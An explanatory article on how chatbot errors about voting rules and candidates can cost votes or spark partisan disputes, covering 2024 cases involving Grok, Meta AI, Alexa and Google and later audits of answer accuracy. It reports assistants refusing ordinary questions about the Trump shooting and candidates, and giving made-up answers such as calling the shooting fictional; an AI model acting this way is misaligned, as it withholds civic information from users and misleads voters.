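# Small factual errors by AI chatbots and their political consequences

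## How a small factual error becomes politically consequential

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions about when to register to vote, which documents to bring and who is standing. Some answers contain small mistakes, such as a deadline that is wrong by a few days, a missing form of accepted identification or a list of candidates that omits one name. A voter who relies on such an answer may miss the chance to vote. If the voters who rely on it lean towards one party, a mistake that doesn't look political may reduce that party's vote.

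Most of the research concerns the United States, from the presidential election year of 2024 to the midterm elections for Congress and state offices on 3 November 2026. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day and about a tenth get news from them, according to surveys cited in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Only a small share of voters knowingly ask a chatbot about politics and elections, but about 60 per cent of people read AI-written summaries of search results, so voters can come across AI-written answers about politics without seeking them.

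Readers need some American voting terms to follow the evidence. Each state writes its own election rules, and counties do much of the work of running elections. Voters register first, and where they can choose a party when they register, as in Nevada, officials can publish counts by party. Same-day registration lets a person register and vote in one visit. Depending on the state, voters cast their ballots at a polling place on Election Day, at an early-voting site in the days or weeks before, or by mail. Many states call a mail ballot an absentee ballot. If the signature on a returned mail ballot does not match the one on file, the voter can often cure the ballot, which means fixing the problem so that the ballot counts. Officials set aside a provisional ballot until they confirm that the voter is eligible. In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the general election that follows.

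### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

A chatbot's factual error affects an election only if a voter believes it and then does something, or fails to do something, because of it. The result can be a missing vote or a changed belief about the election. In June 2026, Muse Spark, a model made by Meta, twice gave de la Fuente and colleagues the wrong date for the midterms, 4 November. Someone who believed this and meant to vote in person on the last possible day would have found the polling place closed. The error would not have harmed someone who had mailed a ballot in October or who happened to see the news on the Monday.

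Surface accuracy is whether each statement in an answer is true. The consequence of an answer is what a person who relied on it would do or come to believe. Either can be bad while the other is fine. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, invited election officials and AI experts to question five models. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, wrongly named the Secretary of State as the official who administers elections in Arizona. It is hard to see how that error would keep anyone from voting. By contrast, it is true that registration by mail in Nevada closes 28 days before Election Day, but a person who reads this three weeks before the election, and reads nothing about same-day registration, will probably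 conclude that it is too late to vote.

A procedural error is a wrong, outdated or missing fact about when, where or how to vote, or about who may vote. The Nevada example is also an omission, because it leaves a gap in an otherwise correct answer that could keep someone's vote from counting. Evaluators can find omissions only if they know what a full answer contains, so they compile a reference answer from official sources and score each reply against it. De la Fuente and colleagues scored the possible consequence of a reply, grading it as incomplete when its core was correct "but a voter following it could hit a failure", such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

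A lost vote is a harm whichever party it would have gone to. Participation loss is the number of votes that people do not cast, or that officials do not count, because of an error. Partisan tilt is the net change in the margin between two parties. If an error keeps 1,000 people from voting, of whom 520 would have chosen one party and 480 the other, the participation loss is 1,000 votes and the tilt is 40. Two errors that affect opposite parties can cancel out in the tilt, but their participation losses add up, so a tilt of zero is not evidence that no voters were harmed. An asymmetry is an uneven spread of errors, or of their consequences, between groups of voters or parties.

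### Four sources of political direction

An error about a voting rule that applies to everyone can still affect one party's voters more. In Nevada's 2024 general election, registered Democrats returned 268,175 mail ballots and registered Republicans 202,640, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *2024 General Unofficial Turnout* (2024). At early-voting sites, 247,263 Republicans and 150,160 Democrats voted. If an error had made the same small fraction of each party's mail voters lose their ballots, it would have affected about four Democrats for every three Republicans. The same fraction lost at early-voting sites would have meant about five Republicans for every three Democrats. The Nevada Independent's *2024 Election Day Live Blog* (2024) reported that 13,906 mail ballots needed a signature cure that afternoon, including 6,383 from voters registered with neither major party, 4,026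 from Democrats and 3,497 from Republicans. State officials said the problem was most common among young voters, who may not have a settled signature. A wrong curing deadline would therefore have hurt more voters from outside the major parties than from either one, and the records don't show which party those voters prefer.

Some facts are about a particular candidate or party. If a chatbot omits someone from a list of candidates for an office, the omission could harm that candidate even if supporters of every party read the list equally often.

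The political effect of an error also depends on who asks the question. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer about a rule that applies equally to everyone. If one party's supporters ask about the rule twice as often as the other's, they will get the wrong answer about twice as often. An evaluator who has only the answers cannot detect this difference, because it comes from how often each group asks.

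Finally, an error can feed an existing dispute, even if it doesn't cause anyone to miss a deadline. When the testers in January 2024 asked whether there was voter fraud in Georgia, Claude answered that it had no definitive evidence either way and that reasonable people could disagree. By then, several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's 2020 victory there. When asked where officials were counting ballots in Houston, Llama 2 answered that the location was sensitive and not public, although it is public information, and then gave a wrong location. Someone already inclined to suspect a secret count would find support in that reply. The raters in the study by Angwin and colleagues counted such answers as harmful because they could lead people to misunderstand what election workers do, though the raters did not always agree on what counted as harmful.

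### Campaign hats in Texas

Two answers from the same tests show how these sources work in practice. Both are now historical, because the companies have replaced all five models tested (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral).

One question was whether a voter in Texas may wear a MAGA hat to the polls. MAGA stands for "Make America Great Again", Donald Trump's campaign slogan. Under Texas law, wearing an emblem relating to a candidate, measure or party on the ballot is a Class C misdemeanor, a minor offence, if done inside a polling place or within 100 feet of its entrance (Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, 2025). All five models failed to state that this rule prohibits the hat when Trump is on the ballot. GPT-4 replied, "Yes, you can wear your MAGA hat to vote in Texas", and added that state law did not prohibit political apparel at the polls.

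A voter who believed this would wear the hat to the polls. Harris Votes' *Vote In Person*, the voting guide for the county that includes Houston, warns that a voter in campaign clothing may have to remove it or cover it up. A spokeswoman for the Texas Secretary of State told The Texas Tribune that voters in campaign gear could be turned away. *Can you wear a Trump or Harris hat to the polls?* (Deliso, 2024) reports that the sheriff of Bexar County said several voters had come in clothing supporting a candidate during early voting in 2024. Most people who are told about the rule can take off a hat and vote. They lose their vote only if they leave, out of anger or because they have nothing on under a campaign shirt, and don't come back. So probably few of the voters who believe the error would lose their vote because of it.

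Any votes lost to the error would probably be mostly Republican, because most people who ask about a MAGA hat own one. This skew comes from who asks, because GPT-4's statement was about political apparel in general and would have misled a Democrat in a Biden T-shirt just as well.

Claude's reply shows that an accuracy score can miss differences in the consequences of errors. It gave no definite answer, suggested that the decision lay with the precinct judges (the officials in charge of each polling place), and told the user to "be prepared for potential objections or requests to remove or cover it up". The raters judged this incorrect and unanimously called it biased. It understated the law, but unlike GPT-4's reply it gave a warning, and a voter who followed it would have come to the polls ready to take off the hat and would very likely have voted.

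### Same-day registration in Nevada

The testers also asked how to register to vote in Nevada, which has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Four of the five models wrongly gave a deadline weeks before the election. The fifth, Llama 2, mentioned same-day registration but added a proof-of-residency requirement that did not apply to voters with a driver's licence.

Nevada's Secretary of State, Francisco Aguilar, took part in the testing and said that anybody using the chatbot close to the election "would have never voted". That is too broad, since most adults who ask are presumably registered already, and some of the rest would hear the truth from a friend or a campaign. But Aguilar is right about unregistered people who ask in the last weeks and believe the answer. Unlike the Texan in the hat, they never reach a polling place where an official could correct the mistake, so close to one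 vote is lost for each of them.

It is much harder to say which party would lose more of these votes, but the evidence suggests Democrats would. Aguilar, a Democrat, expected chatbot users to be young, and young people are also the most likely to need to register. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Voter Registration Statistics* (2024) show 55,716 Democrats, 36,639 Republicans and 117,151 nonpartisans among the state's active voters aged 18 to 24 in November 2024. In national research, CIRCLE (2024), a centre at Tufts University that studies young people's civic participation, found that same-day registration goes with higher voting among the young. Burden, Canon and colleagues examined three presidential elections in *New evidence shows that letting people vote early benefits Republicans* (2018) and concluded that registration on Election Day tends to help Democrats, because it brings out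 people who were undecided about voting.

Nevada's own records do not bear that out. The state counts the people who use same-day registration in person, and the parties come out almost level:

| Nevada same-day registrants | Democrats | Republicans | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all | 23,297 | 24,001 | 19,629 | 66,927 |
| 2020, first-time registrations only | 9,929 | 11,840 | 8,238 | 30,007 |
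| 2022, all | 9,215 | 9,839 | 7,618 | 26,672 |
| 2022, first-time registrations only | 2,544 | 2,703 | 2,163 | 7,410 |

The 2020 figures come from the Nevada Secretary of State, and the 2022 figures come from the same office's *2022 General Election Turnout* (2023). Republicans lead slightly in every row. First-time registrants are the more informative group, because the others were only updating an existing registration and might have voted without doing so.

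These findings are compatible because the table describes everyone who used same-day registration, while the error would reach only those who asked a chatbot. If the askers resembled the people in the table, the error would have almost no partisan effect, or would slightly hurt Republicans. If they were much younger, it would probably hurt Democrats. More than a quarter of the registrants belonged to neither major party, which adds uncertainty, and Grimmer and Hersh conclude in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* that even real changes to election law have marginal effects on turnout and ambiguous effects on the winner. The Texas and Nevada errors may therefore hurt different parties, but only the direction of the Texas error is reasonably certain. A simple tally would count each of a model's two answers as one error, whichever party it hurt.

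### Why chatbots give outdated answers

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so without further help its answers cannot reflect rules that changed later. Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's head of trust and safety, said the company directed users to an outside voting site in 2024 partly because it did not train its model often enough to provide real-time information about specific elections. A cut-off date can hardly explain the Nevada answers, however, since the state had introduced same-day registration years before the tests. More likely, older pages and pages about the many states with early deadlines outnumbered the correct ones in the training text. Models can also hallucinate, producing statements that neither a source nor the facts support. Mixtral, for example, gave Nevada registration deadlines with no apparent origin and a registration link that did not work.

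Most chatbots can now search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. This method, known as retrieval, helps a good deal. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested six newer models with web search switched on, only a third of the replies that cited no source were complete, far below the rate for all replies. But an answer is only as current as the page it draws on. In February 2026 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Nevada Voter Info* (2026) gave the online registration deadline as five days before Election Day. By 9 September the agency's *Nevada* page (2026) gave it as Election Day. A chatbot that used a stored copy of the February page in October would have cited a government source and turned people away from online registration too early.

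Five of the six models gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for curing a mismatched signature. Their answer was five business days after the election, but a temporary law had changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. In the midterms, a voter who relied on the outdated deadline of Tuesday 10 November could miss the true one, Sunday 8 November. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the cause was hard-to-find current information rather than weak models.

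Even current information can mislead voters if a chatbot leaves out a condition. Same-day registration in Nevada requires a valid Nevada driver's licence or identity card, and Democracy Works (2026), a nonpartisan group that publishes voting guides, warns that polling places may not accept other documents. A chatbot that corrected the 2024 error by telling everyone they could register on the day would send a newcomer with only a California licence to the polls for nothing. Models also omit conditions that they can state when asked directly. Utah requires voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the models were asked about this rule, 10 of 12 replies included the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine included the digits, and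 only four of those nine included the signature check.

Official sources sometimes disagree, which makes the reference answer itself uncertain. Harris County's guide and the wording of the Texas statute both limit the ban on campaign clothing to candidates, measures and parties on the current ballot. But in October 2025, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Issues Regarding Electioneering for the November 4, 2025 Uniform Election* (2025), the state's elections division told local officials that the ban applied "regardless of whether they are or are not on the ballot". Clothing about an issue or an organisation, such as the National Rifle Association or Black Lives Matter, was still allowed, and the presiding judge at each polling place was to decide doubtful cases. The Texas Secretary of State's *Election Advisory No. 2026-07* (2026) repeated the broader ban before the March primary.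 Trump was not on the ballot in November 2026, so a Texan who asked about a MAGA hat that autumn could wear one to vote under the county's guide but not under the state's.

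## Single errors that became political disputes

Four errors by AI systems and search tools became national news during the 2024 presidential campaign because people thought they favoured a candidate. On 13 July a gunman shot at Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. On 21 July President Joe Biden withdrew, and Vice President Kamala Harris soon replaced him as the Democratic candidate. Three of the errors arose from these events, and the fourth from Harris's surname.

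### Grok and the ballot deadlines

Grok is the chatbot on X, the social media platform owned by Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump. Within hours of Biden's withdrawal, Grok was replying to users that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states" and naming nine: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. On 5 August the chief election officials of five of those states called the reply false in an open letter to Musk (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). All nine states could still accept a new candidate. *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed* (Jindal and Sherman, 2024) lists deadlines from 20 August in Washington to 10 September in Indiana.

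The cause of the error is unknown, and the officials have not reported any technical explanation from X. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, told the Guardian that Grok draws on top posts on X, which can make its answers less accurate (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2024). Before Biden withdrew, PolitiFact had found similar rumours on X, claiming that deadlines had passed in Wisconsin, Georgia and Nevada. None of those states is on Grok's list, so Grok did not simply copy that rumour. Outdated rules don't explain the list either, because although Ohio and Alabama had moved their deadlines that spring, the old dates, 7 and 15 August, were also still in the future.

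Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but screenshots of its reply reached millions of people on several platforms. Some people who shared it also changed its meaning. In *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee*, Payne (2024) examined an Instagram post that added a headline above Grok's list, claiming that Biden's name could not be removed in these states, that nobody could be added, and that the Democrats had lost more than 130 electoral votes, about half the number needed to win. Grok's reply contained none of these claims. Biden's name was not yet on any state's general election ballot, because the party had not chosen its nominee.

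The error could have misled people about Harris, and only to her disadvantage, though it could not have stopped anyone from casting a ballot. A Democrat who believed it might have seen little point in donating or volunteering, and a Republican might have concluded that any ballot with Harris's name on it was unlawful. Voters who later saw Harris on their ballots would have known they could vote for her, but they could still have suspected that she was there illegally. The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024) connects Grok's replies to a public discussion of whether Harris would be a legitimate candidate.

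Steve Simon, Minnesota's Secretary of State and a Democrat, asked his counterparts in all the listed states to sign the public letter to Musk. Three Democrats did, along with Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, a Republican appointed by a Democratic governor. The Republican-run offices in Ohio and Indiana confirmed that they had not signed. But Republican officials had already contradicted the claim about the deadlines. Alabama's Secretary of State did so on the day Biden withdrew, and Indiana's did so the day after.

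X was slow to correct the error, which Grok repeated until 31 July, ten days after Biden's withdrawal. On 25 July, the Minnesota Star Tribune's *X’s AI chatbot ‘Grok’ spread misinformation about Minnesota’s ballots* (2024) reported that a company representative had told officials to expect an update in August and had pointed to Grok's disclaimer, which asks users to verify its answers. Simon called this "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug". The officials had also asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. X told them on 21 August that it would direct such users to the federal site Vote.gov instead, according to a later statement from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported that the link appeared above Grok's answer, so the chatbot still answered election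 questions.

### Meta AI and the shooting

Meta AI is the assistant in Facebook Messenger and Meta's other apps. In late July 2024, X users posted screenshots of its replies about the attempt on Trump's life (Cercone and Swann, 2024). It refused to answer one user's question about the attempt, then gave the same user a detailed answer about Harris's campaign. When another user asked why there was so much information about Harris and so little about the shooting, Meta AI replied that the assassination attempt was "a fictional event", whereas Harris's campaign was real.

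Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, attributed the refusal and the denial to different causes in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). He wrote that the company had programmed the assistant not to answer questions about the shooting because the model's training data predated it and early reports were confused. In a small number of cases the assistant answered anyway and sometimes denied that the shooting had happened. Kaplan called these replies hallucinations. The "fictional event" reply fits that account. The user had asked the model to explain a difference caused by the company's rule, and the model, which probably had no information about the rule, made up a reason.

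Few adults in the United States can have relied on Meta AI to learn that someone had shot at Trump. The replies more likely harmed people who had already heard the conspiracy theory that the shooting was staged and now had a reply from Meta's own product to support it. That would have hurt Trump, if anyone, but none of these replies contained a wrong date or rule that could keep someone from voting.

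Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google", and his son Donald Trump Jr. accused big technology companies of interfering in the election to help Harris. Other errors that week made the accusation look stronger. Meta had put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump with his fist raised, because its software confused it with a doctored version. Google's autocomplete suggested "president donald duck" and left out the shooting. In August, *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024) announced an investigation by the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer. He wanted to know whether the cause was technical error, a safety policy or "a specific intent to mislead". By then Kaplan had acknowledged a policy and an error, but denied bias.

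The refusals probably lasted about two weeks. Three PolitiFact staff members repeated the users' questions on 29 and 30 July, and all got a summary of the shooting. One also got the false answer that Harris had not announced a run for president. Kaplan wrote on 30 July that Meta had updated the replies, should have done so sooner, and was still correcting the remaining denials.

### Alexa's reasons to vote for Harris

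On 3 September a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman questioning Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa said it could not promote a party or candidate when she asked why she should vote for Trump, but when she asked the same about Harris, it called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". Other users got the same uneven answers, though not on every device. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* reports that the Echo Show, another Alexa model, answered the question about Trump with the date of the 2020 election and the question about Harris with a remark about Alaska.

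The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) cites internal company documents that connect the fault to Info LLM, a language model Amazon added to Alexa in late 2023 to make it more accurate. The change had at first reduced errors on political questions. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites a source familiar with a briefing that Amazon gave to congressional staff. According to this source, Amazon employees had written fixed refusals for questions about why to vote for Trump or Biden, but not for Harris, because few people were asking about her. From 21 July to 2 September, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times.

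These figures also limit how many votes the error could have moved. Before the video appeared, people nationwide were asking Alexa for reasons to vote for Harris about five times a day in total, and some had presumably already decided how to vote. The video then got millions of views, so most people who heard Alexa praise Harris probably heard it as evidence against Amazon.

Trump's spokesman, Steven Cheung, called it "BIG TECH ELECTION INTERFERENCE!" The next day Senator Lindsey Graham (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the different responses "suggest that Amazon technology is interfering in the election". Amazon noticed the problem within an hour of the video appearing and blocked the Harris answers within two hours. It later apologised to the House Judiciary Committee's staff and added refusals for all the candidates.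 But the gap in its rules had existed since Harris entered the race six weeks earlier. Cheung said that Amazon would not have found the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media, which is plausible because so few people were asking about Harris.

### A polling-place map for "Harris"

The dispute on Election Day, 5 November, concerned an ordinary Google search feature, not a chatbot. People who searched for "where to vote" saw a panel where they could enter their registered address and find nearby polling places, as Google had announced in October. The panel also appeared for "where can I vote for Harris" but not for "where can I vote for Trump". Google explained that the name "Harris" triggered the panel because it is also the name of a county in Texas.

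FactCheck.org's *Google’s ‘Where to Vote’ Search Result Reflects Quirk of Candidate Surname* (2024) describes a test of this explanation that anyone could run. The results depended on place names rather than party. The panel also appeared for Vance, the surname of Trump's running mate and the name of a county in North Carolina, and for common surnames that are also place names, such as Jones and Franklin. It did not appear for "Kamala" or, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, for Walz, the surname of Harris's running mate.

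Google's results contained no false statements about voting. A Trump supporter who included Trump's name in a search for polling places missed a convenient form but could find it by leaving the name out. Google said that very few people include a candidate's name in such searches. Any loss of votes must have been close to zero.

The political reaction was much larger. Musk reshared a post about the difference and posted about it twice more within about half an hour, once writing, "This is so messed up". Google replied within an hour of the first of these posts and fixed the panel within another hour. Musk thanked the company for the clarification, but other accounts took the words "fix is coming" as a confession. Early the next morning, one of them was still predicting that a Trump administration would investigate Google for election interference.

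### Similar disputes since 2024

In autumn 2025, Rhian Lubin of The Independent searched Google for "is trump in cognitive decline" and got a notice that no AI summary was available, while the same question about Biden brought up a summary. Alexa had also declined to answer about Trump but answered about a Democrat. Google's refusal, however, kept unwelcome material about Trump out of view, which raised suspicions that the company was shielding him.

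In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. OpenAI called this a technical glitch, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary. The warning might well have led cautious donors to close the page. Its direct effect would have been on Republican donations, and it would have affected votes only by reducing what Republicans could spend.

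### Real and perceived partisan effects

An error has a real partisan effect if it changes what one party's supporters do, or what voters believe about one candidate, more than it does for the other side. It has a perceived partisan effect if people come to believe that a company is helping a candidate. The size of one effect is a poor guide to the size of the other. In the Google map case, the real effect was almost nothing, but the perceived effect reached a very large audience. The Alexa fault could in principle persuade the few people who asked about Harris and also anger the many people who watched the video.

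Grok's error was the one that could most plausibly have had a real effect, because it was a false statement about whether a candidate could stand, and many people who saw it had no reason to doubt it. But it was less dangerous to an individual voter than the wrong Nevada registration deadlines that chatbots gave earlier in 2024. Similarly, Simon was less alarmed by the reply itself than by the possibility that Grok's next mistake would be about who can vote, where, or during what hours.

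A perceived effect can still do damage. People who believe that a search engine or chatbot is working against their candidate may stop trusting its correct answers, including those about polling places and deadlines. They may also trust the election result less. These cases include no measurements of such changes, so the harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

### From a one-sided error to a deliberate one

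In his letter, Graham infers election interference directly from an uneven pair of answers. The inference is weak because ordinary faults also produce uneven pairs. Suppose a system has a one in ten chance of failing on any question, whichever candidate the question names, and users try 100 questions, each once with Trump's name and once with Harris's. In about 18 of the 100 pairs, the system will fail for exactly one candidate, about nine times for each. Someone who published only the nine failures for Trump would seem to have strong evidence of bias, even though the system is unbiased.

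Changing the names is a better test. Google's map also included Vance, which would be unlikely if the aim were to help Democrats. Google said its search suggestions failed for both parties, with "President Ba" bringing up "President Barbie" rather than Barack Obama, and "vice president K" bringing up nothing. Meta AI's false answer about Harris's campaign is also better explained by poor handling of recent news than by a plan to help her. Alexa had even made an error in Trump's favour in 2023, when it told users that fraud had "stolen" the 2020 election. The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* attributes this to a bad source rather than to the new language model. Alexa's later error probably had a different cause, so the earlier one is only modest evidence about it.

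Some of the companies' explanations are better supported than others. Outsiders could check Google's account of the map. Amazon's account rests on internal documents and a briefing, which agree with each other but both come from Amazon. Meta's rests only on Kaplan's statement, and there is no explanation for Grok.

The critics were partly right that the companies had designed their chatbots to behave this way. Amazon's employees deliberately made Alexa refuse to give reasons to vote for Trump, and Meta's made its assistant refuse to discuss the shooting. Both companies said they did this out of caution, but Amazon had not extended its refusal to Harris, and Meta had no reason to block questions about her campaign. A company can therefore cause a one-sided result through its own choices without intending to favour anyone. It can also be at fault for how long an error lasts. Election officials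 had told X about the false deadlines by 25 July at the latest, and Grok repeated them for six more days. That delay doesn't show that X wanted to hurt Harris.

### Which errors become disputes

Three of the four errors from 2024 seemed to hurt Trump. This is not evidence that errors in general tended to hurt him, because an error becomes a public dispute only if somebody notices it, records it and shares it with an audience. In 2024 Trump's supporters were well placed to do all three. Graham's letter mentions "a widespread belief among conservatives" that technology companies favour liberal causes, and people with that belief had a reason to look for examples. Musk, who had millions of followers, could make an example widely known within minutes. When the search suggestions failed for both Trump and Obama, the posts that spread were about Trump.

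Errors that are easy to see also get more attention. Two answers about two candidates fit into one screenshot, and readers need no expert knowledge to find them unfair. A wrong deadline looks like a right one unless the reader already knows the date. Researchers caught the outdated curing deadline for Arizona only because they had a reference answer to compare it with. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported on these less visible errors in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 per cent of chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent had errors that could mislead a voter.

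The famous cases show that a small error can set off a partisan dispute, but they cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots make mistakes or which party those mistakes harm more. To estimate either, researchers have to choose the questions in advance and count every answer, including those nobody would have complained about.

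## Audits of chatbot answers on how to vote

Researchers audit a chatbot by asking it a fixed set of questions and scoring every answer. Audits of answers about voting have found very different error rates. In January 2024, panels of experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. In early 2026, an audit of ChatGPT and Google found no factual errors, but two audits later that year found that 12 to 14 per cent of answers were outdated or wrong. Chatbots improved over this period, but much of the difference comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

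### Many questions once, or a few questions often

Angwin and colleagues took questions from the advice pages of local election offices and from recent local controversies, and the experts who rated the answers added some of their own. Five models each answered the final 26 questions about registration, voting and vote counting, which gave 130 answers. The raters came from a group of more than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists. They worked in nine teams of two to six people and checked the answers in a single day, relying on the officials' knowledge and on internet searches.

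The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published a much broader audit on 3 September 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Seven of the 15 covered the same topics in every state, such as voting by mail and identification, and the other eight covered the state's own rules or recent changes. Current and former election officials advised on what voters ask. The audit also included five leading questions per state, based on disputed or false claims about elections.

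In mid-June the researchers asked six models every question once in English and once in Spanish. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, Muse Spark and V4 Pro, which is made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave 2,400 answers, 900 of them to ordinary questions in English.

The States United Democracy Center, an American elections non-profit, asked far fewer questions but repeated them many times. Its report *AI and Elections* (2026) covers ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results, because voters are more likely to come across these than any other AI product. In September and October 2025, the researchers asked how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was in each of six states. They collected 497 answers, or about 12 from Google and 16 from ChatGPT for each question in each state. In January and February 2026,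 they dropped Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin and kept Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They added questions about polling places, mail ballots, counting and candidates, and collected another 402 answers.

Audits that ask many questions once and audits that ask a few questions repeatedly can both miss errors. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, a researcher who asks once has a 90 per cent chance of recording it as correct. An average over 900 answers is still a fair estimate of the overall error rate, because errors missed on some questions turn up on others, but the result for any one question is unreliable. Repetition makes the result for each question reliable, but a rate based on a few questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of election law. States United's first-round error rate for Google, 6.9 per cent, was based on 18 combinations of state and question.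 If Google's summaries had misstated one date in one state every time, that mistake alone would have produced an error rate of 5.6 per cent.

### What the auditors counted as an error

Raters in the 2024 tests judged separately whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. Angwin and colleagues counted a rating only if more than half of the team agreed. Their definition of inaccuracy covered "misleading or untrue information", so a true but misleading statement could count. An incomplete answer failed to respond in a meaningful way or left out enough to mislead a reader. A harmful answer encouraged harmful activities, interfered with "a person's access to their rights", or used falsehoods to damage a reputation.

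States United used a narrower test that measured surface accuracy. Its researchers checked the factual claims in each answer against official state election websites and marked the answer inaccurate if any claim was wrong. They recorded separately whether the answer was complete and whether it mentioned the state's election site.

De la Fuente and colleagues gave each answer a single code. A complete answer was current, correct and sufficient. An incomplete answer was correct on the main point but left out a detail whose absence could make a voter's attempt fail. An outdated answer presented an earlier election's arrangements, or a law that had since changed, as current. An inaccurate answer contradicted the reference answer in some other way, for example by inventing a document or describing a conditional outcome as automatic. A language model first compared each answer with the reference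 answer and listed possible problems, then seven analysts assigned the codes.

Giving each answer a single code makes the results easy to total, but it combines the answer's accuracy with its possible effect on the voter. An answer counts as incomplete depending on what could happen to the voter, but as outdated or inaccurate only if it contains a false statement. In English, 12 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate, and ISD concluded that these answers could meaningfully mislead users and affect their ability to vote.

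That figure includes answers whose false statements had no bearing on the question, although they might still have confused someone. It leaves out the 16 per cent of answers that were incomplete. Some of these lacked only a useful detail, but others gave no deadline to a user who had asked about procedures, or didn't mention that a voter without the required identification could cast a provisional ballot. The share of answers that could have led someone to lose their vote is therefore below 29 per cent, but the codes are not detailed enough for a closer estimate.

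Two other audits counted wrong answers separately from answers that could harm voters. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, tested five chatbots with questions about voting with a disability. More than a third of the answers contained false information, and a quarter could discourage or prevent someone from voting. The October 2026 study mentioned earlier, which was conducted for the group Innovating for the Public Good and reported by NPR, found that 13.9 per cent of answers were wrong or outdated and 5.9 per cent had errors that could mislead a voter. Fewer than half of the faulty answers were therefore potentially misleading to voters.

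### From half wrong to about one in eight

In January 2024, majorities of the rating teams judged 51 per cent of the answers inaccurate, 40 per cent harmful, 38 per cent incomplete and 13 per cent biased. The figures rose to 63 per cent inaccurate and 49 per cent harmful when answers faulted by only one rater were included. Some of the mistakes were basic. Llama 2 told a user that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. When asked about voter identification in North Carolina, four of the five models left student ID cards off the list of accepted documents.

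GPT-4 was the most accurate model, with 19 per cent of its answers rated inaccurate, against nearly half for Claude and more than 60 per cent for Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. It did better partly because it said less. When the teams asked where to vote in seven different postcodes, GPT-4 declined to list polling places and linked to official sources instead. Gemini often listed addresses, many of them outdated or outside the area, and was wrong for six of the seven postcodes. Inaccurate answers were also longer on average than accurate ones. But GPT-4 left out important information about as often as the other models.

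The comparison between models warrants some caution because each model gave only 26 answers. The raters could also see which company's model had written each answer, and the answers always appeared in the same order, so a rater's opinion of a company or tiredness towards the end of a list could have affected the scores. None of these problems could plausibly explain an overall error rate of about half.

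By June 2026 chatbots' answers were much better. In the ISD audit, 71 per cent of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions were complete, 16 per cent incomplete, about 6 per cent outdated and about 6 per cent inaccurate. Spanish answers were worse. GPT-5.5 gave complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent, while a lower group of Grok, Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek and Muse Spark ranged from 61 to 66 per cent. With 150 questions per model, five-point differences can easily arise by chance, so the order within each group means little, but the 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok is unlikely to be due to chance.

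De la Fuente and colleagues also found that the models that cost more to run gave better answers. Across both languages, GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per answer and gave complete answers 86 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek cost 1.7 cents and did so 51 per cent of the time. Their data do not support their conclusion that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get incomplete guidance, because they deliberately tested the models that each company offers for free, including GPT-5.5, the best and most expensive to run. To find out whether subscribers get better answers, researchers would have to compare the free and paid versions of the same chatbot.

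### How much a zero error rate means

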